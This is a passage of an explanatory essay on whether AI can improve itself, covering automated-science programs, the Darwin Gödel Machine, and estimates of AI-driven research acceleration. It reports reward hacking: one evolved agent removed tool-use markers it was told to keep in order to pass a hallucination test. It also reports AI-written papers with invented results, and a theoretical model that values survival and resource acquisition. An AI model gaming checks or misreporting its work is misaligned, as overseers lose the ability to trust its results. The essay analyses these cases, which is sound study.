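2. It chooses its own topics, and explains in publications how it made each discovery and why the discovery matters.

The Nobel Prize in Kitano's challenge is a symbol of quality. He would consider the challenge met in practice once the Nobel committee had trouble telling whether a candidate was a person. He pointed out that people took Bitcoin's inventor, "Satoshi Nakamoto", seriously without ever learning who that was.

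Kitano wanted a machine to test as many hypotheses as possible, important or not. Human scientists pick the projects that seem most likely to matter, so they may skip several dull discoveries that a great one depends on. One of his examples is plastic that conducts electricity. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far more of a chemical than anyone would have chosen to try, and the thin film that formed eventually led to a Nobel Prize.

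Kitano also drew on the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, outplayed the earlier AlphaGo, which had started from human games. He acknowledged that science is harder to search than Go. The number of possible hypotheses is unlimited, published findings contain errors, and an experiment takes far more time and money than a simulated game. He therefore wanted to begin with only hypotheses about which molecules cause which biological processes, and have robots test them.

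Such robots existed on a small scale. One called Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast enzymes, and another, Eve, found that a compound developed against cancer might also work against malaria. But people had specified the problem and the procedure in detail. Kitano cited an analysis of 1,628 papers that found commercial robots could carry out 86 to 89 percent of the experimental protocols. He still expected the cycle of hypothesis and experiment to limit the speed of the whole system.

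Kitano's other main example is Shinya Yamanaka's discovery of four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. There are nearly 7 × 10^15 ways to choose four genes from about 20,000, so a robot that tested a million sets a day would need about 18 million years. Yamanaka made the search feasible by using databases to narrow the field to 24 candidates, then leaving them out one at a time. Kitano called the choice of which hypotheses to sample one of the most important areas for research. A machine that could make that choice well would have something close to scientific judgement.

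### What AI discovered in 2026

The clearest result to compare with Kitano's goal is the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours, according to Noahpinion. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the problem is comparable in importance to the discoveries he had in mind. The result does not show that a machine can choose its own topics, as he also requires, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these problems since 2000. The ten problems that OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced by August, according to Axios, were also long-standing, and solving a problem already considered important takes less judgement than noticing a new one.

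In biology and chemistry, a machine also has to test its ideas by experiment. Kitano cited a robot system that found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million possible combinations, but people had given it the procedure to tune. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to people who had developed an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but they had chosen the problem themselves. No known AI system has chosen its own question in biology or chemistry, had robots run the experiments and made a Nobel-level discovery.

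### A program that writes papers

Sakana avoided the laboratory by automating research on machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a program of that name that takes a project from idea to finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, described a more independent version in the journal *Nature*. It works like this:

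1. A language model proposes ideas within a field that the user names. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes the code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images finds fault with the graphs, the program marks the attempt as faulty. It can then repair that attempt or try a different one.
3. It goes through four stages in this way: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. The best attempt at each stage becomes the starting point for the next.
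4. It writes the paper from its notes and looks up references.
5. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

In 2025 the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two scored below it. Sakana AI says the top paper scored higher than 55 percent of the human-written papers. The team then withdrew it, as planned for any accepted paper.

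Passing review at this workshop was not very difficult, since it accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a typical submission's chance of acceptance, there was a 97 percent chance that at least one would get in. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The experiment shows that the program can sometimes produce an ordinary workshop paper, which nobody had automated before.

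Lu and colleagues also found that newer language models wrote better papers, but the scores came from the Automated Reviewer. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in its training data, it and human reviewers both had a balanced accuracy of 66 percent, which is the average of the success rates on papers that deserve acceptance and papers that do not. Judged against the conference's decisions, human reviewers rejected 52 percent of good papers and accepted 17 percent of bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer rejected 17 percent of good papers and accepted 52 percent of bad ones. Because it accepts about half of bad papers, the Automated Reviewer is a weak test of a program that is good at sounding plausible.

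The trend is probably real. Llion Jones, Sakana's chief technology officer and a co-inventor of the transformer, said in a talk reported in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026) that the program did not work at first, and that waiting for the next generation of language models was enough to fix it. He said one drawback of this success is that people now submit AI-generated papers to every AI conference, and reviewers find them so tedious that they have AI read them. Jones said he could "imagine" Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 being right.

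In the harshest outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the first version to make recommendation software use less energy. They had to write a working experiment in a special format and supply two starting ideas, because a topic alone was not enough. Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The system classed a well-known training technique as new, and one experiment meant to save energy used more computing. Some papers contained invented results, and one section consisted of the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

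Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate close to a deadline. But they were impressed that each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human work, and they regarded the faults as technical hurdles. The later version does not need the prepared code, though Lu and colleagues still list shallow ideas, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations among its common failures.

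The AI Scientist studies AI, so its findings could in principle improve its successors. So far, however, the improvement has come from better language models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Good's loop requires a program that can do research on AI, and the results of that research must make the next program a better researcher.

### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine closes that loop on a small scale. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, an idea of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, now Sakana AI's chief scientific adviser. A Gödel machine would rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it had proved that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this about a complicated program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test and takes the rest of its method from evolution.

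They started with one coding agent, a language model connected to two simple tools. One tool ran commands, and the other edited files but could only overwrite a whole file at a time. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
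3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive keeps weak agents because a later change may build on them. The chance of being picked is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the agent's score as a fraction and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that scores 50 percent and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine offspring its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that scores 20 percent. The best agent on one test descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

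That test was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real problems in Python projects. The other test, Polyglot, consists of exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the full system with three restricted versions. The Polyglot scores are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
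| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. If the original agent makes every change, the system improves but does not get better at improving itself. Letting the improved agents make the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, or about two fifths of the total gain. Agents that had become better at coding had also become better at redesigning coding agents, as Good's argument requires. The comparison is not quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version in which the original agent made every change cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues also left open whether a longer run would produce further gains.

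Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a few lines, to keep track of earlier attempts, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best answer. On the full set of Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

In one experiment, the team asked the system to fix a flaw in language models, which sometimes wrote that they had run a tool when they had not. The program attached markers to real uses of tools, and the test checked for those markers in the model's own text, where they meant that the model had invented the result. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers, although it had been told to leave them alone. A loop that selects for high scores will also select for ways of cheating the test, and a more capable system could find ways that are harder to spot.

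### What the program leaves fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program around a language model, including its tools and working methods. The model itself stays the same throughout the run. People set the tests and the procedure for choosing which earlier versions to modify, and these stay fixed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the code that trains the model, but they did not attempt this because training is expensive.

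Their results from moving the finished agents to other language models show how much this matters:

| Language model | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the improvements work with any model. The SWE-bench results are convincing, because a newer model gained nothing there until it had a better program around it. On Polyglot, the better program's advantage almost disappeared. The system had evolved that agent with o3-mini, a weaker model at these tasks, and may mainly have learned to make up for o3-mini's weaknesses. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the starting agent's score from 14.2 to 32.0 percent, slightly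 more than self-improvement had achieved. If the model limits how far the agent can improve, this kind of loop levels off until somebody trains a better model.

Later systems loosen some of the restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs instead of by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, without a long evolutionary run beforehand. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, and they have improved in several fields.

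On 5 June 2026 Sakana announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, as API Evangelist's *AI Makes AI* (2026) records, and Schmidhuber is involved in directing its research. The company hopes to make progress through groups of self-improving systems, without competing to build the largest model. The Decoder lists the projects behind the laboratory. In one of them, LLM-Squared, language models design better ways to train other language models, which comes closer to improving the model itself than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

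A model could also try to improve by training on its own writing. *Large Language models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that this does not lead to a singularity by itself, because a model that imitates its own output has no independent way to tell better from worse. A trusted test, such as the rules of a game, provides a way to do that. The Darwin Gödel Machine has such a test, so its gains in coding are real, but it improves only at what the test measures.

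### When a model could build its successor

Ryunosuke Ishizaki and Mahito Sugiyama of Japan's National Institute of Informatics examine what it would take to include the model in the loop in their 2024 paper *Large Language Models*. Their conclusion is much more open than that of Noriko Arai, who works at the same institute and thinks that computers cannot understand meaning, though their paper is purely theoretical.

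They imagine a model that writes programs, runs them and rates the results itself. It counts a result as good if it helps the model to survive, keep its goals, become more intelligent or acquire resources. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever it rated highly, and the next round begins. Let c(t) be the complexity of the most complex code that the model can write in round t. It rises from round to round until it reaches a maximum, c_max. Let γ (gamma) be the complexity of all the code needed to train such a model from the beginning. Self-improvement takes off only if

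c_max > γ

A model that meets this condition can write the whole program that produces its successor. Ishizaki and Sugiyama explicitly link this to Chalmers's "extendible method" in their poster for the institute's 2024 open house.

Suppose complexity is measured in lines of code. The model can write 10,000 lines in the first round, and then gains 10,000 in the second, 5,000 in the third, 2,500 in the fourth and so on, so its maximum, c_max, is 30,000. If the training code has 27,000 lines, the model passes the threshold in the fourth round. If the code has 35,000 lines, the model keeps improving forever but never reaches the threshold. The maximum depends on the model, the instructions it uses to rate itself and the data it started with, so improving any of these could raise the maximum above the threshold.

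Nobody can apply the condition yet, because Ishizaki and Sugiyama do not say how to measure complexity. Counting lines of code does not work, because the program nanoGPT trains a small language model with about 600 lines, and AI systems can easily write that much. By that measure they passed the threshold for a small model years ago, without an explosion. Writing code that trains an equally good model is only reproduction. To improve on itself, a model has to find a better design, which may take just a few new lines of code but a great many experiments to discover. The condition is therefore best read as a minimum requirement. It also leaves out chips and data, since the analysis assumes ample computing resources.

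Ishizaki and Sugiyama then ask how fast the number of models, N, would grow if the condition held. With limited resources, a population normally grows quickly at first and then levels off. They add a term for models that become better at acquiring and using resources:

dN/dt = N(aN² − (k/L)N + k)

Here k is the initial growth rate, L is the population that the resources could originally support, and a is the strength of the new effect. If a is greater than k/(4L²), the bracket is always positive and growth never stops. For large N the equation is close to dN/dt = aN³, so growth is hyperbolic and N would reach infinity at a finite date. But this result depends on the added term, for which they give no measurement. N also counts models without regard to their ability. A larger population could do more research, but the equation could hold even if none of the models were more intelligent than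 the first.

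## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Good's argument works only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires. Researchers express this condition using r, the returns to research, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does the research, progress keeps speeding up if r stays above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. A 2025 estimate that assumes a fixed supply of chips puts r between 0.5 and 2, so either outcome is possible. By late 2026 AI was speeding up research at leading companies, at one of them by perhaps 70 percent, but those companies were also adding compute. Forecasters disagree about how far the speed-up could go without the extra compute. Some expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation around 2040.

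### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Each doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

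The general version has two equations. S is the efficiency of AI software, E is total research effort to date, and c is a constant:

S = E^r

dE/dt = cS

The second equation applies once AI does all the research, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research per year. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, with twice as many researchers to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

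2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years | no finite time |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | no finite time |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | no finite time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
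| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Growth is hyperbolic whenever r is above 1, so the formula must break down within the time in the last column. Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, a condition as narrow as the one Quiggin found in the demand for computing. Forethought suggests that people might deliberately keep progress near that point by tightening restrictions when AI improves alarmingly fast and loosening them when it slows, as governments did with lockdowns during the pandemic.

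Progress could be very fast for a while even without an explosion. With r at 0.7, software still improves 32-fold in the first ten months, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to a year of today's progress from software, chips and spending combined. An explosion would also be hard to recognize early on, because the first three doublings take 2.7 months with r at 1.2 and 4.2 months with r at 0.7.

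The figure of one month for the first doubling is a guess. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. Training a leading model takes so much computing that the same chips can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy could replace a good researcher, the sudden increase in research effort might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first such systems might need hours of computing to match a few seconds of human thought. In that case, the jump would come later, as their running costs fell.

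### Estimates of r

While people still do the research, r can be estimated as roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought cites a study of many kinds of algorithms, which found that the typical kind became 28 percent more efficient a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year over a similar period. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which Forethought warns readers to treat with particular caution.

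The most relevant estimate comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to measure effort and arrived at a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It made similar estimates for other fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
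| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

These figures measure only some of the ways in which software improves. The image-recognition estimate covers the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. It leaves out new abilities, as well as fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training, which multiply the gains from better training methods. Forethought thought each omission might justify up to doubling r, and its best guess for r was 1 to 4. It then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed compute, because researchers' computing power grew every year during the period when the historical gains were made.

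The final range is a considered judgement based on thin data. For language models, Forethought could cite only a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r is at least as high as for image recognition. Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure effort, since a field that doubles in size may take in many people who contribute little. That would make r look lower than it is for a company's best staff. At the low end of the range, where r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at the high end, where r is 2, each takes 30 percent less time.

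### How fast the methods are improving

Algorithmic progress is the part of r that researchers can now measure best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same test. The best models gained about 0.6 units a year on this scale, which Epoch AI describes as the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues then used records of training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. They estimated that better software reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, halving it every 4.6 months.

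This method counts any gain that compute does not explain as a software gain, including gains from better training data. It also doesn't measure how much research the gains required, which is needed to calculate r. A sixfold gain is 2.6 doublings, but r depends on how effort is defined. If effort means people, and the total work they have done doubles in a year, r is 2.6. If effort means compute, and that grows fivefold a year as it has for leading training runs, r is only 1.1.

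In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave further evidence of algorithmic progress, which he wrote had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. If outside estimates of compute grew faster than actual compute, studies that rely on them will have attributed to compute some of the gains that came from software.

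However, Kaplan's figures cover only each model's final training run. A company may use far more compute on the experiments it runs to learn how to train the model with so little. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so small training runs don't show that research doesn't need a growing supply of chips.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. Scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributed this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI had made real contributions to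 the design of the newest models.

Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Kaplan added that companies could easily game the measure. For the question of self-improvement, the most useful part of Pachocki's account may be the explanation of the 2026 gains, because faster progress can look like a feedback loop even when people and chips caused most of it.

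AI progress had sped up before. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, and Epoch AI traced the change to reasoning models. Those models were a new method, and one good method can speed up progress without making the next one easier to find.

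### What OpenAI's agents get done

Companies can also look at the research process itself. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that November, then reported how often its agents finished research tasks without help:

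| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, 35 percent of attempts to launch them, and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI Revealed That Its AI Agents Already Complete Almost Half of Research Tasks* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would overstate the improvement, or they may have begun to hand over harder jobs as the agents improved, which would understate it.

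Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000. By then the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May.

The ideas still came mostly from people. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the agent supplied key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

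An agent can finish a task without speeding up research, because research, like an economy, can have weak links. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that hard-to-automate tasks could limit progress. If agents made 46 percent of a researcher's work take no time and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish 1.85 times as fast. Improving the agents further on those tasks would not make the researcher any faster.

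OpenAI's figures for results are consistent with such a bottleneck. *OpenAI's AI Agents Already Complete 46% of Short Research Tasks by Themselves* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that frontier models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster. The comparison is rough, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. Most of the growth in agents' work also came in the last few months, so much of its effect would not yet have reached a finished model. Even so, an elevenfold increase in agents' work had evidently not made progress close to 11 times as fast.

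AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small experiment by a team from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after tests on poor or invented data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the text and carried on. Both finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

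Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, this kind of work is much closer to what an intelligence explosion requires than tasks that take a few hours and have a clear end. The agents failed mainly at deciding what to pursue, an ability Kitano had identified as central to a machine scientist.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

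METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is the strongest evidence of a feedback loop so far. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, in which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

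Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports alternative estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The older Anthropic scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The share of the speed-up due to AI is less certain than the speed-up itself, and METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

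The index is biased because it consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and these are the easiest tasks for companies to train models on. Infobae's *Anthropic Has Not Put the Brakes on AI* (2026) lists this among METR's own reasons for caution, along with the possibility that progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If messier abilities such as research judgement improved less, the true speed-up in AI's usefulness for research was below 1.9.

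Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to tell by how much. METR took no payment, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

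Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a worker who finishes sooner may only wait longer for something else. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report that May, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

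Counting code gives a figure between the two. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used several standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, and in all of them it more than doubled. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when an AI writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

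METR's result surprised even people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

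### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

If software improves but the number of chips stays the same, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought halved its estimate of r because of this objection.

In a simple model, the pace of progress depends on researchers' total output to the power β (beta) and on compute to the power 1 − β. If both grew equally fast in the past, holding compute fixed multiplies r by β. If r was 1.4, it stays above 1 only when β is above 0.71, so the loop would die out even if compute accounted for only 30 percent of past progress.

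The figures from Anthropic give a very rough idea of β. If AI made researchers 12 times as productive but progress only 1.7 times as fast, β is about 0.21, and an r of 1.4 drops to 0.3. If AI only doubled their productivity, β is about 0.77, and r stays just above 1. The true value is probably between these. The lower estimate is too low because the polls are likely to exaggerate the productivity gain and recent work has not yet had its full effect on progress. The higher estimate is too high because a doubling was the minimum in Kwa's models. With an r of 1.4, the loop fizzles for most of this range, but with an r of 3, near the top of Forethought's range, it keeps accelerating for any β above a third.

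Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given size takes a tenth of the compute to train, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of that size. Developers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think might choose better experiments, catch mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as changes to the software around a model, which is the part that Sakana AI's self-rewriting program improved.

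These replies are good for questions that small models can answer. They help less if the valuable discoveries concern effects that appear only in the largest models, because training the largest model a company can build always takes a big part of its chips. Ideas may also run out faster with a fixed supply of chips than they have so far, because researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, whereas each past increase in computing power let them try methods that nobody could have tested before.

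METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but this doesn't settle the question, because compute was still growing and progress might have been much slower if that growth had stopped. OpenAI's September data are similarly limited. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Codex use and the supply of compute had also grown, so nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

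OpenAI's staff seem to regard compute as the scarcer resource. When the company asked 101 of them what share of their team's resources they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40 percent of the people or 30 percent of the compute. Hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but the answers suggest that if AI labour were unlimited, the supply of chips would be the main constraint on the loop.

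### Whether training takes too long

Even with enough chips, each new generation of AI may take months to train, which limits how quickly AI can improve itself if every improvement requires a new model. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could give its next model the equivalent of ten times as much training and still finish in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 20 percent shorter than the one before, all the runs together take no more than ten months.

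Developers currently choose long training runs because they get more out of their chips that way. In a fast-moving loop, a model that took three months to train would be out of date before it was ready, so developers would have good reason to accept a smaller model sooner. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. That seems right as long as useful training runs can keep getting shorter. If some abilities require long practice on long tasks, the runs would at some point stop getting shorter, and so would each turn of the loop.

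Long training runs do not rule out frequent new models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. But companies can train several models at once. If the third was already in training when the second was finished, the second can't have done much to design it. The pace of self-improvement depends on how long a finished model takes to improve its successor, which can be much longer than the gap between models.

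### Whether ideas get harder to find

The estimates of r already allow for researchers finding the easy improvements first. With r at 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 64 percent more work than the last. But the estimates do not allow for the possibility that r itself may fall. There must be some best possible software for a given set of chips, and as AI approaches it, r has to fall to zero.

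Forethought doubts that this limit is close. Human intelligence was merely the first on Earth good enough for science, and there is no reason to suppose it is near the maximum. Training an AI system also takes far more computation than a brain is estimated to use while growing up, so learning could become much more efficient. Neither point shows how quickly r would fall as AI approached the limit, and progress could become very slow long before then.

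Even if a falling r eventually ends an explosion, the explosion could still be harmful, because it could change AI more in half a year than people had in several years. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and drops by 0.05 with every doubling of software efficiency, and the first doubling takes a month. Progress then speeds up for eight doublings, the quickest of which takes about 17 days, before r reaches 1 and progress starts to slow. By then, less than six months have passed and software is 256 times as efficient as at the start.

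METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be an important obstacle over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### 2027 or 2040

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They defined this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task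 before 2028.

They reached the first date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
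| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods assume no further acceleration from automation, so the forecast for 2027 could hold even if r is not above 1. It does require the recent pace to continue for about a year and the measures to reflect what a top researcher does. Several of the methods draw on the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

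The full model is also hard to trust after the surprise that led to the update. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. But the measurement is uncertain, and at the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2. Either the model or the measurement could be wrong, and the group moved most of the way towards the measurement.

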